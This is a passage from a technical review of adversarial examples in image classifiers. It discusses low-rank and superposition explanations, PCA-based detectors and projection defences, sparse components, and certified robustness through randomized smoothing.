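The proof uses a single step of length ε within V, against the projected gradient. To first order, this step lowers the score by at least αε‖∇f(x)‖, with an error of at most Lε²/2 due to curvature. The limit on ε keeps this error below half of the first-order decrease, so the score falls by at least αε‖∇f(x)‖/2. This is enough to reach zero if the input is close enough to the boundary.

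For a linear classifier with standard normal inputs in 784 dimensions, the projection of the weight vector onto a random 28-dimensional subspace has about √(28/784) = 0.19 of the vector's length. A perturbation within that subspace must therefore have a length of about 5.3 to move an input as far towards the decision boundary as an unrestricted perturbation of length 1 can. The typical input has a length of 28, and a perturbation of this size changes about 68 per cent of the positive predictions.

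An attack confined to a few directions works better when the gradients of many inputs share those directions. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that if the k leading principal components of the normalised gradients hold a share s of their variance, then at least a fraction 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of inputs have a share α or more of their gradient's length in the subspace these components span. With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, that is at least about 87 per cent of inputs. In a LeNet trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 8, a single component dominated, and perturbing images along it alone quickly changed many predictions as the allowed perturbation grew. A single direction can also be enough to change the predictions of the two-layer ReLU networks that Melamed and colleagues study.

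None of these conditions involves the variance of the data. A subspace of low-variance components can meet them as well as a subspace of high-variance ones if it contains the gradients, so the theorem is compatible with every explanation of why a network is sensitive. The theorem covers only two classes, and for trained networks Dohmatob and colleagues can verify the conditions only when the hidden weights are random or, in two-layer networks, stay close to their initial values.

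### What "low-rank" means for a perturbation

Two papers from 2026 report that adversarial perturbations occupy few dimensions, but in different senses. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a classifier with C classes has only C scores. To first order, the shortest adversarial perturbation of an image is parallel to the difference between two score gradients, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions.

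This argument applies to one image at a time because gradients differ between images, so it does not give a small subspace that works for all images. It also stops being exact once the perturbation is long enough to change the gradients, which is why Paiton and colleagues could find 50 perpendicular adversarial directions in networks with only ten classes.

To study the rank of images as grids of numbers, Liu and colleagues decomposed the colour channels of 1,000 images into singular values before and after an attack. The relative change was close to zero for about 70 per cent of the singular values on ImageNet and about 80 per cent on a collection of bird photographs. Perturbations rebuilt from the largest 20 per cent of their singular values had a median length of 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the original perturbations.

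The low rank of these perturbations is a real regularity, but it constrains them less than it seems to. A 224 × 224 matrix with a fifth of the maximum rank still has about 18,000 free values, or 36 per cent of the total. Rank is also unrelated to frequency, because every DCT pattern, including the finest checkerboard, is a product of two waves and so has rank 1. We therefore cannot infer from low rank whether a perturbation lies along strong or faint components.

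These directions can carry over from one network to another. Liu and colleagues learned a set of directions from one network and used them to restrict a query-based attack on another with a different architecture. Against a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the median perturbation length fell from 1.63 to 1.07. Independently initialised networks start with different random weights, so the directions they share must come from the data or from features of their design. Frozen initial weights may add to a network's sensitivity, but they cannot explain its sensitivity along these shared directions.

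In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) find a much smaller subspace that again depends on the input. For each image, they take the pattern of negative values that a ReLU layer removes and carry it back to the input through the weights of the earlier layers, which gives one input direction per layer. Their MNIST convolutional network has three ReLU layers, and its two pooling layers are together equivalent to four more, so each image has seven such directions in the 784-dimensional input space.

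They attacked the network with AutoAttack, allowing perturbations with up to a tenth of the image's norm, and then removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven directions.

| Perturbation | Attack success |
|---|---|
| As found by AutoAttack | 28.01% |
| After removing a random seven-dimensional part | 25.42% |
| After removing the part in the seven computed directions | 9.20% |

Removing less than 1 per cent of the dimensions thus eliminated about two thirds of the effect. The seven directions are much weaker individually. Moving images along one direction at a time, by up to three times the distance allowed for AutoAttack, changed 7.79 per cent of predictions, compared with 1.88 per cent for random directions. The perturbations evidently combine the seven directions with each other or with other directions.

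The experiment also does not show that the network would be robust without these seven directions. Johnson and Rim removed them from perturbations that had already been computed, so an attack designed for the other 777 dimensions might still succeed. Their evidence comes only from MNIST, and they did not compare the seven directions with the principal components of the data.

### Superposition as a rival explanation

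Mouton compares the measured spread with several explanations of adversarial examples. The spread fits poorly with the idea that perturbations move an image towards the average of another class, because Mouton would expect that movement to be along high-variance directions. It is compatible with perturbations that leave the data manifold, with the dimpled manifold model, and with the view of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that networks use predictive patterns people cannot see. The measurement therefore does little to distinguish between these last three explanations.

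In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works on ordinary inputs because few features are present at a time. But an adversary can slightly activate many features whose overlaps with one target feature add up.

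Gorton and Lewis's toy model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. If it represented each feature by a vector of unit length and spread the vectors evenly, a perturbation of length 1 could change the weighted sum for one reconstructed feature by √(100/20) ≈ 2.2, compared with 1 if the features did not overlap. They controlled superposition by changing how often features were present. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except when pairs of features were arranged in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, roughly halving the overlap between features.

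In this model all features vary equally, so the sensitivity does not depend on low-variance input directions. The toy experiments are good evidence that this separate mechanism can operate.

Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so experiments on real networks can only vary robustness and measure how superposition changes. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different degrees of adversarial training, and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. At a given sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as less superposition. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351.

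They know of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error. But adversarial training may also make networks respond less to faint input variation, as the large growth in high-frequency margins suggests. Activations with less of this detail would be easier to reconstruct even if features overlapped as much as before. The additional active features are ambiguous too, since any input unlike the training data might activate many features weakly. Comparing networks of different widths trained on the same data could help, because width affects how much features must overlap but not the variance of the inputs.

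### Robustness off the manifold and readable gradients

The direction of a network's gradient also affects what people can learn from it. In ordinary networks the gradient with respect to the image usually looks like noise, while in robust ones it often resembles parts of the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) attribute this resemblance to off-manifold robustness, meaning that a model is more robust to changes off the data manifold than to changes along it. They prove that the gradient of such a model lies approximately on the manifold, where changes look natural to people.

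To first order, the margin in a set of directions is inversely proportional to the length of the gradient's component in those directions. If the margin off the manifold is ten times the margin along it, 99 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold. This is hard to achieve because so many directions lead off the manifold. With Shamir and colleagues' 128-dimensional surface for CIFAR-10, the typical slope per direction would have to be almost five times smaller off the surface than on it just to make the two margins equal. Their ordinarily trained network was far from this, since attacks perpendicular to the surface needed almost no additional length.

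Srinivas and Bordt show that Bayes-optimal classifiers, which make the best possible use of the label information in the data, are robust to perturbations off the data manifold. They found the same off-manifold robustness in networks made robust by penalising large gradients, averaging predictions over random noise, or adversarial training. Networks with more of this robustness had gradients that more closely resembled those of generative models, a resemblance they use to measure how meaningful a gradient looks to people.

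The same happens in the two-component regression example. Making the model robust shifts its gradient almost entirely from the low-variance component to the high-variance one, so an adversary must then change the input along the component where natural inputs vary most.

However, more robustness is not always better. Srinivas and Bordt distinguish weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, and find that which kind a model has affects both its accuracy and how meaningful its gradients look. In the regression example, a model that predicts zero for every input is the extreme case of excessive robustness.

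## Detecting and defending with low-variance principal components

Ordinary networks respond to faint patterns that natural images hardly contain. A defender can therefore look for unusual activity along the low-variance components, or remove those components before the image reaches the classifier. Researchers have tried both since 2016, but most of the early gains shrank when attacks targeted the defense and classifier together.

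### Flagging images by their faint components

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) built a detector that uses PCA whitening, the rescaling that produced the most extreme tilt in Tanay and Griffin's experiments.

1. Compute the mean and the principal components of the training images.
2. Subtract the mean from a new image and find its coordinate along each component.
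3. Divide each coordinate by the standard deviation of the training data along that component.
4. Take only the last, lowest-variance entries and compute how much they vary within this one image. Flag the image if the result is unusually large.

After step 3, every coordinate has a variance of 1 across natural images, so the detector's value for a natural image should be around 1. A change of size δ along a component with variance λ adds about δ²/λ to the square of that coordinate, so the same change adds much more along a low-variance component than along a high-variance one.

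Suppose that the detector uses four components, and that an adversary changes the image by 0.02 along each of them.

| Standard deviation | Natural coordinate | After whitening | Perturbed coordinate | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | −0.012 | −1.2 | −0.032 | −3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| 0.005 | −0.004 | −0.8 | 0.016 | 3.2 |

The perturbation is only 0.04 long, but it raises the variance of the four whitened entries from 0.7 to 6.5. A change of 0.02 along a leading component with a standard deviation of 5 would move the whitened entry by 0.004.

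Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the detector on two attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, here 10/255 of the pixel range. The iterative attack takes many steps of 1/255. They kept only adversarial images that the classifier assigned to a randomly chosen wrong class with more than 50 per cent confidence. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a random adversarial image has a higher detector value than a random natural one, which would be 50 if the detector guessed.

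| Data set | Components used | Fast gradient sign | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 10,000 to 12,288 | 100 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 to 3,072 | 100 | 92.8 |
| MNIST | 700 to 784 | 100 | 100 |

They also tried to evade their own detector by restricting the iterative attack to images with a typical detector value. The attack found none on MNIST and failed for 92 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that evasion appears difficult, but warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

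### The border of MNIST digits

Within a year, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten detectors, including this one, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They generated adversarial images with their own attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that makes the network predict a chosen class. They then compared the average size of the coordinates along each principal component in natural and adversarial images.

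The original finding held on MNIST. Clean and adversarial images did not differ in the leading components but differed greatly in the last ones, and the detector caught adversarial examples made by attackers who did not know about it. But the difference came from the black border of the images. The last principal components consist mostly of border pixels, and the last 74 together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical adversarial perturbation makes these pixels slightly positive.

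This explains why, in the original paper, the detector's value for every fast-gradient-sign image on MNIST was more than 10 billion standard deviations above the natural average. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the total variance of a 784-pixel image is at most 196, so the typical standard deviation along the last 74 components is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Dividing by a number this small turns a change of 0.001 into at least 500 billion standard deviations. At this scale, the detector effectively checks whether the border is exactly black.

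On CIFAR-10, where no pixels are always black, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. Perturbation length may explain much of the disagreement with the earlier result. Changing all 3,072 values by 10/255 gives a perturbation of length 2.2, whereas the shortest perturbations that Carlini and Wagner found for a CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.17. The detector's value grows with the square of the length, so if both perturbations were spread over the components in the same way, the longer one would add more than 150 times as much as the shorter one. The iterative perturbations averaged 0.43 in a related test, so they would add about six times as much as one of length 0.17. The comparison is rough because the networks differed.

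Attackers who knew about the detector evaded it. Hendrycks and Gimpel's failed search had shown only that one search did not work. Carlini and Wagner found the same problem with other detectors, which often looked much stronger than they were when tested with the most obvious adaptation of an attack.

If the shortest perturbations change border pixels, which are black in nearly every training digit, the network must respond to those pixels. In a fully connected network, the initial weights that training leaves unchanged, as described by Melamed and colleagues, would produce this response. In a convolutional network, shared filters could produce it. This sensitivity is a poor basis for detection because an adversary can perturb the input in many other directions.

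### Training on the leading components only

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, removed the low-variance components instead of monitoring them. They projected the training images onto the k leading components, trained a classifier on the result, and applied the same projection to every test image. Projecting the test images makes the classifier exactly invariant to the discarded components, whatever its weights. Projecting only the training images would not guarantee this, because a fully connected network can keep the response it had at initialization to directions absent from its training data.

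The argument for removing low-variance components starts with linear classifiers, which need large weights to use them. Removing these components loses the classifier some information but hinders the adversary far more.

In a linear support vector machine trained on the ten MNIST digits, many principal components with very low variance had large weights, and weights tended to fall as variance increased. The exception was the first component, which had the largest weight of all because it is closely aligned with the difference between the class means.

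In Tanay and Griffin's best-regularized classifier for 3s and 7s, by contrast, the weights grew with the standard deviation of the data. The amount of regularization probably explains the difference. Bhagoji and colleagues summed the errors over all 60,000 training images but added only one term for the weight norm, which makes the regularization weak. Their pattern resembles the one Tanay and Griffin saw with too little regularization, so stronger regularization might have achieved part of what the projection did.

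The table shows the effect of the projection when the adversary knows about it and attacks the whole system. The last two columns give the percentage of inputs that the attack could make the classifier misclassify. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units, and the smartphone data are motion measurements from people doing six activities.

| Classifier and data | Components kept | Accuracy, before and after | Perturbation length | Fooled without projection | Fooled with projection |
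|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, MNIST | 80 of 784 | 91.5%, 90.6% | 0.5 | 99 | 20 |
| Network, MNIST | 40 of 784 | 97.5%, 96.7% | 1.0 | 65 | 30 |
| Network, MNIST | 40 of 784 | 97.5%, 96.7% | 1.5 | 90 | 64 |
| Linear, smartphone | 70 of 561 | 96.7%, 94.4% | 0.5 | 77 | 48 |

Adversaries who knew about the projection fooled the linear MNIST classifier on 20 per cent of inputs with perturbations of length 0.5, while those who didn't know about it fooled the classifier on only 2 per cent. Testing only against uninformed adversaries would have overstated how well the defence worked.

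The linear classifier's robustness improved much more than the network's. The perturbation length needed to fool the linear classifier on half the inputs rose from 0.16 to 0.95, a factor of 5.9. The length needed to fool the network on 90 per cent of inputs rose from 1.5 to 2.16, a factor of 1.4. If a classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction and retraining did not change it, keeping 80 of 784 components would lengthen the required perturbation 3.1 times, and keeping 40 would lengthen it 4.4 times. The linear classifier exceeded this baseline, as expected if its weights were concentrated on the low-variance components. The network fell well below it, either because its gradient already lay largely within the leading components or because the retrained network responded more steeply along them.

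Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a softer method, which they call anti-whitening. It multiplies the coordinate along component k by λₖ^(c/2), so that strong components become stronger still and faint ones fainter. For a support vector machine, this is equivalent to replacing the usual penalty on the weights by a multiple of

Σₖ wₖ²/λₖ^c.

With c = 2, the penalty for a weight on a component with variance 0.01 is 10,000 times the penalty for an equal weight on one with variance 1. The classifier can still use the low-variance component, but only if doing so reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty. The most robust linear regression model shrinks its weights in a similar way.

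In a fully connected network, anti-whitening works through both training and the initial weights. With c = 2, it reduces the data's variance along the faint component from 0.01 to 0.000001, so the network learns that component even more slowly. It also shrinks input changes along that component to a hundredth of their size before they reach the initial weights, which reduces the effect of those weights by the same factor. On MNIST, anti-whitening left the network's accuracy at 97.3 per cent. A one-step gradient attack of length 1.5 fooled the network on 34 per cent of inputs, compared with 39 per cent after projection onto 40 components and 72 per cent with no defence.

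### Why projection disappoints on convolutional networks

Carlini and Wagner repeated the MNIST experiment with 26 fully connected networks that used between 9 and 784 components. The most robust one used 25. Fooling it required perturbations nearly three times as large as for the network that used all 784, even when the adversary knew about the projection. This network was still less robust and less accurate than almost any convolutional network without a defence.

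They then projected each image onto the leading components, turned it back into an image and trained a convolutional network on the results. With at least 25 components, this network reached 99 per cent accuracy. It was no more robust than one trained on the original digits. Bhagoji and colleagues had found only a marginal improvement in robustness for a convolutional network, and suggested that projection removes local detail that the convolutional layers need.

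The margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured suggest another reason. Their convolutional network for MNIST had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. If the networks in these experiments were similar, projection mostly removed directions they hardly responded to and left the sensitive ones. A fully connected network has more to gain from projection, because it can keep its initial weights on every low-variance or unused component.

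*Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks* (2016) had already argued that projection alone is not enough. The reduced coordinates are easy to turn back into an image, so an adversarial change in them corresponds to an adversarial image. The paper proposes a mapping that is harder to invert, which makes adversarial images harder to construct but not necessarily rarer. Bhagoji and colleagues instead aimed to increase the distance to the decision boundary.

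Projection can also discard information that the classifier needs, which is the explanation Haldar and colleagues favour. In their example of birds and insects, projection would remove the beak. The beak protects the classifier only against perturbations shorter than half the gap between the classes, so removing it would make the classifier more vulnerable to those perturbations but could make it less vulnerable to longer ones.

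Haldar and colleagues state that dimension reduction does not improve robustness in practice, but neither of the two studies they cite firmly supports this. In the first, *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, Alemany and Pissinou (2020) trained a recurrent network to recognise 12 physical activities from 22 body-sensor measurements of one person. Keeping half of the principal components made the network more robust, but keeping 81 or 27 per cent did not. They conclude that projection helps only if the number of components is close to the intrinsic dimension of the data. Dropping low-variance measurements instead of components made the network more vulnerable. With so few input dimensions, these results may not carry over to images.

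The second study, *PCA as a defense against some adversaries* (Gupte, Banburski and Poggio, 2022), returns to the detector of Jere and colleagues, which computes components within a single image and removes them one by one until the prediction changes. The study does not train on leading components. Carlini and Wagner's convolutional experiment is better evidence for the statement than either study, though it does not show whether lost label information was the cause.

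### Detectors that test how close the boundary is

Gupte and colleagues also tried to repair adversarial images by removing components until the predicted class changed, then returning the new class. They tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs with an ordinary ResNet-18. The second column gives the accuracy of a simple detector on held-out images, and the third shows how often the repair recovered the correct class. The number after each attack is its strength setting.

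| Attack | Detector accuracy | Correct class recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 100% |
| DeepFool, 0.01 | 83.5% | 46.8% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 79.5% | 55.5% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 58.5% | 37.6% |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.03 | 69.5% | 28.1% |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.1 | 64.0% | 11.1% |

Principal components explain little of the perfect score in the first row. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation, so it raises the score of a wrong class only just above that of the correct one. Choosing the class with the second-highest score recovered the correct answer 96.4 per cent of the time. For the other attacks, removing components worked much better than this shortcut but failed on many images. Gupte and colleagues suspect that an adversary who knew about the defence could bypass it, but they did not test this.

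In *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020) compute principal components from the whole data set and add noise along them instead of removing them. Their detector adds random noise to a CIFAR-10 image's coordinates along the last 1,000 of 3,072 components, then classifies the result. It repeats this up to 25 times and flags the image as adversarial if the predicted class ever changes.

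With 25 repetitions, the detector caught every image from the Carlini–Wagner attack and 95 per cent of those from an older optimization attack, but only about 75 per cent of those from PGD and the fast gradient sign method. It wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent of natural images. The detection rates are approximate, since the paper gives both 64 and 69 per cent for the fast gradient sign method with the same settings. A second version stops as soon as the evidence is clear enough. On an equal mix of natural and adversarial images, it needed about two noisy copies per image instead of 13 to 16, with a false-alarm rate of around 5 per cent.

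Yadav and colleagues chose the last components because they expected adversarial perturbations to lie there, although Carlini and Wagner had not found this on CIFAR-10. The detector works if the image is close enough to a decision boundary for random changes along low-variance components to cross it, regardless of where the perturbation lies. It is weaker against attacks that push images further past the boundary. The paper does not test the detector against attacks designed to evade it.

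The low false-alarm rate means that random noise on a third of all components seldom changed the prediction for a natural image. This does not establish that the network is invariant to those components, because random noise is a weaker test than an attack.

### Sparse components

An ordinary principal component usually has nonzero weights on almost all the pixels. Sparse PCA produces components in which most of the weights are zero, but they capture less variance. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue compared the two kinds in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), using MNIST and grey-scale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs. They kept 100 to 200 components, with about 5 per cent of the weights nonzero in each sparse MNIST component, and trained a small fully connected network on the images' coordinates along those components.

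When the adversary could change every MNIST pixel by 0.1 of its range in a single step, accuracy fell below 80 per cent with ordinary principal components but stayed above 95 per cent with sparse ones. At 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary components and about 70 per cent with sparse ones. The gap was wider under attacks with many steps. It was smaller when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of to each pixel, and smaller still for an attack that could only query the network.

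The type of limit matters for the same reason as in linear regression. Changing each pixel by up to ε can move an image's coordinate along a component by up to ε times the sum of the component's absolute weights. If a component of length 1 is spread evenly over 784 pixels, each absolute weight is 0.036 and the sum is 28. If it is spread evenly over 39 pixels, each is 0.16 and the sum is 6.2, so the adversary can move the coordinate less than a quarter as far. Under a Euclidean limit of ε, the adversary can move the coordinate by up to ε in both cases.

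For a linear classifier on top of the components, Steunou and colleagues prove that no per-pixel change of up to ε can alter the prediction if the score exceeds

ε · ‖Wᵀu‖₁.

The rows of W are the components, and u contains the classifier's weights on them. They argue that sparsity makes this quantity smaller, but they prove only an upper bound on it. If every component has length 1, zeros in some places require larger weights in others. A hundred components with 39 pixels each also have 3,900 nonzero weights across 784 pixels, so their combination can still be dense.

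The evidence for sparse components is therefore mainly experimental, and the comparison is with ordinary PCA. It does not establish an advantage over an ordinary convolutional network, the comparison in which the earlier projection defence fell short.

### Certificates from random noise

Defences that resist known attacks may fail against better ones. Randomized smoothing avoids this by proving that no perturbation within a certain distance can change the prediction. It classifies many copies of an input, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and returns the most common class. If that class has probability p > 0.5, the smoothed prediction is the same for every input within a Euclidean distance of

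r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice one has to estimate p from a sample. If all of 100 noisy copies receive the same class, one can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.933, which gives r = 1.5σ.

A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes the noisy images harder to classify. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. Combining smoothing with projection can reduce this difficulty. If the system first projects the image onto 200 components and adds noise only along those, the noise has a length of about 7.

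The guarantee still covers perturbations in every direction. Projection never makes a perturbation longer, so a guaranteed radius of r in the kept components implies a radius of at least r for the whole image. A perturbation entirely within the discarded components has no effect. The classifier again loses the label information in those components, and it must still tolerate noise along the ones that remain.

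A guarantee against per-pixel changes also requires knowing how far such changes can move the projected image. Researchers have estimated the subspace with a sparse form of PCA, which can keep that distance small for the reason given above.

### Smoothing along the data

A certificate can also be restricted to changes that occur between natural inputs, such as a slightly more open mouth or a different skin tone in a photograph of a face. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026) does this by shaping the noise to fit the data around each input.

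The method finds the 500 nearest neighbours of an input x and computes the principal components of this neighbourhood. It then adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²λₖ along local component k. Dividing each coordinate by √λₖ turns this into ordinary smoothing with equal noise in all directions, so the usual proof applies. In the original coordinates, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λₖ along component k.

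Suppose the local variances are 0.04 and 0.0001, σ is 0.5, and all 100 noisy copies receive the same class. Then r is 0.75, and the certificate extends 0.15 along the first direction and 0.0075 along the second. If ordinary smoothing with the same σ also gave a unanimous vote, its certificate would extend 0.75 in every direction.

The table compares the two methods on 100 test images per task. In the first task, a ResNet-18 decides whether a person is smiling. In the second, a network labels each pixel of a face as eye, lip, hair and so on. The values are the percentages of images or pixels for which the prediction is both correct and certified.

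| σ | Smiling, equal noise | Smiling, local noise | Pixel labels, equal noise | Pixel labels, local noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93 | 92 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| 0.10 | 72 | 92 | 90.5 | 94.0 |
| 0.50 | 45 | 92 | 26.9 | 84.3 |
| 1.00 | 45 | 86 | 27.0 | 67.8 |

The 45 per cent with equal noise is not useful robustness, because the smoothed classifier had begun to label every face "no smile". With local noise, the perturbed images still looked like faces, and the classifier still worked.

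Niazi and colleagues point out that the same σ does not produce equally large perturbations, so the columns do not compare certificates of equal size. They also compared noise of equal length and found that confining the noise to the local components was an important part of the improvement, and that scaling it by the local variance helped further.

These certificates do not cover all small perturbations. Five hundred neighbours vary along at most 499 directions, far fewer than the number of pixel values in a photograph. The ellipsoid has zero width in every other direction, so even a tiny change in one of them falls outside the guarantee. Niazi and colleagues designed the method for natural variation rather than for adversaries, and they do not claim that it protects against every small change.

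The guarantee also holds only if the noise keeps the shape computed at x when the input changes. A system given only the changed input would find different neighbours and use different noise, so it could return a different class even if that input is inside the ellipsoid. Ordinary smoothing avoids this problem because it uses the same noise distribution for every input.

Tanay and colleagues' tilted boundary shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. In the example with data on the horizontal axis and weights (1, k), noise shaped by the data stays on that axis. The classifier's scores there don't depend on k, so the certificate is the same whether the boundary is upright or almost flat. Yet with k = 100, moving the point (1, 0) down by just over 0.01 changes its class. Projecting every input onto the horizontal axis before classifying it would remove this weakness and keep the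 horizontal distance to the boundary at 1.
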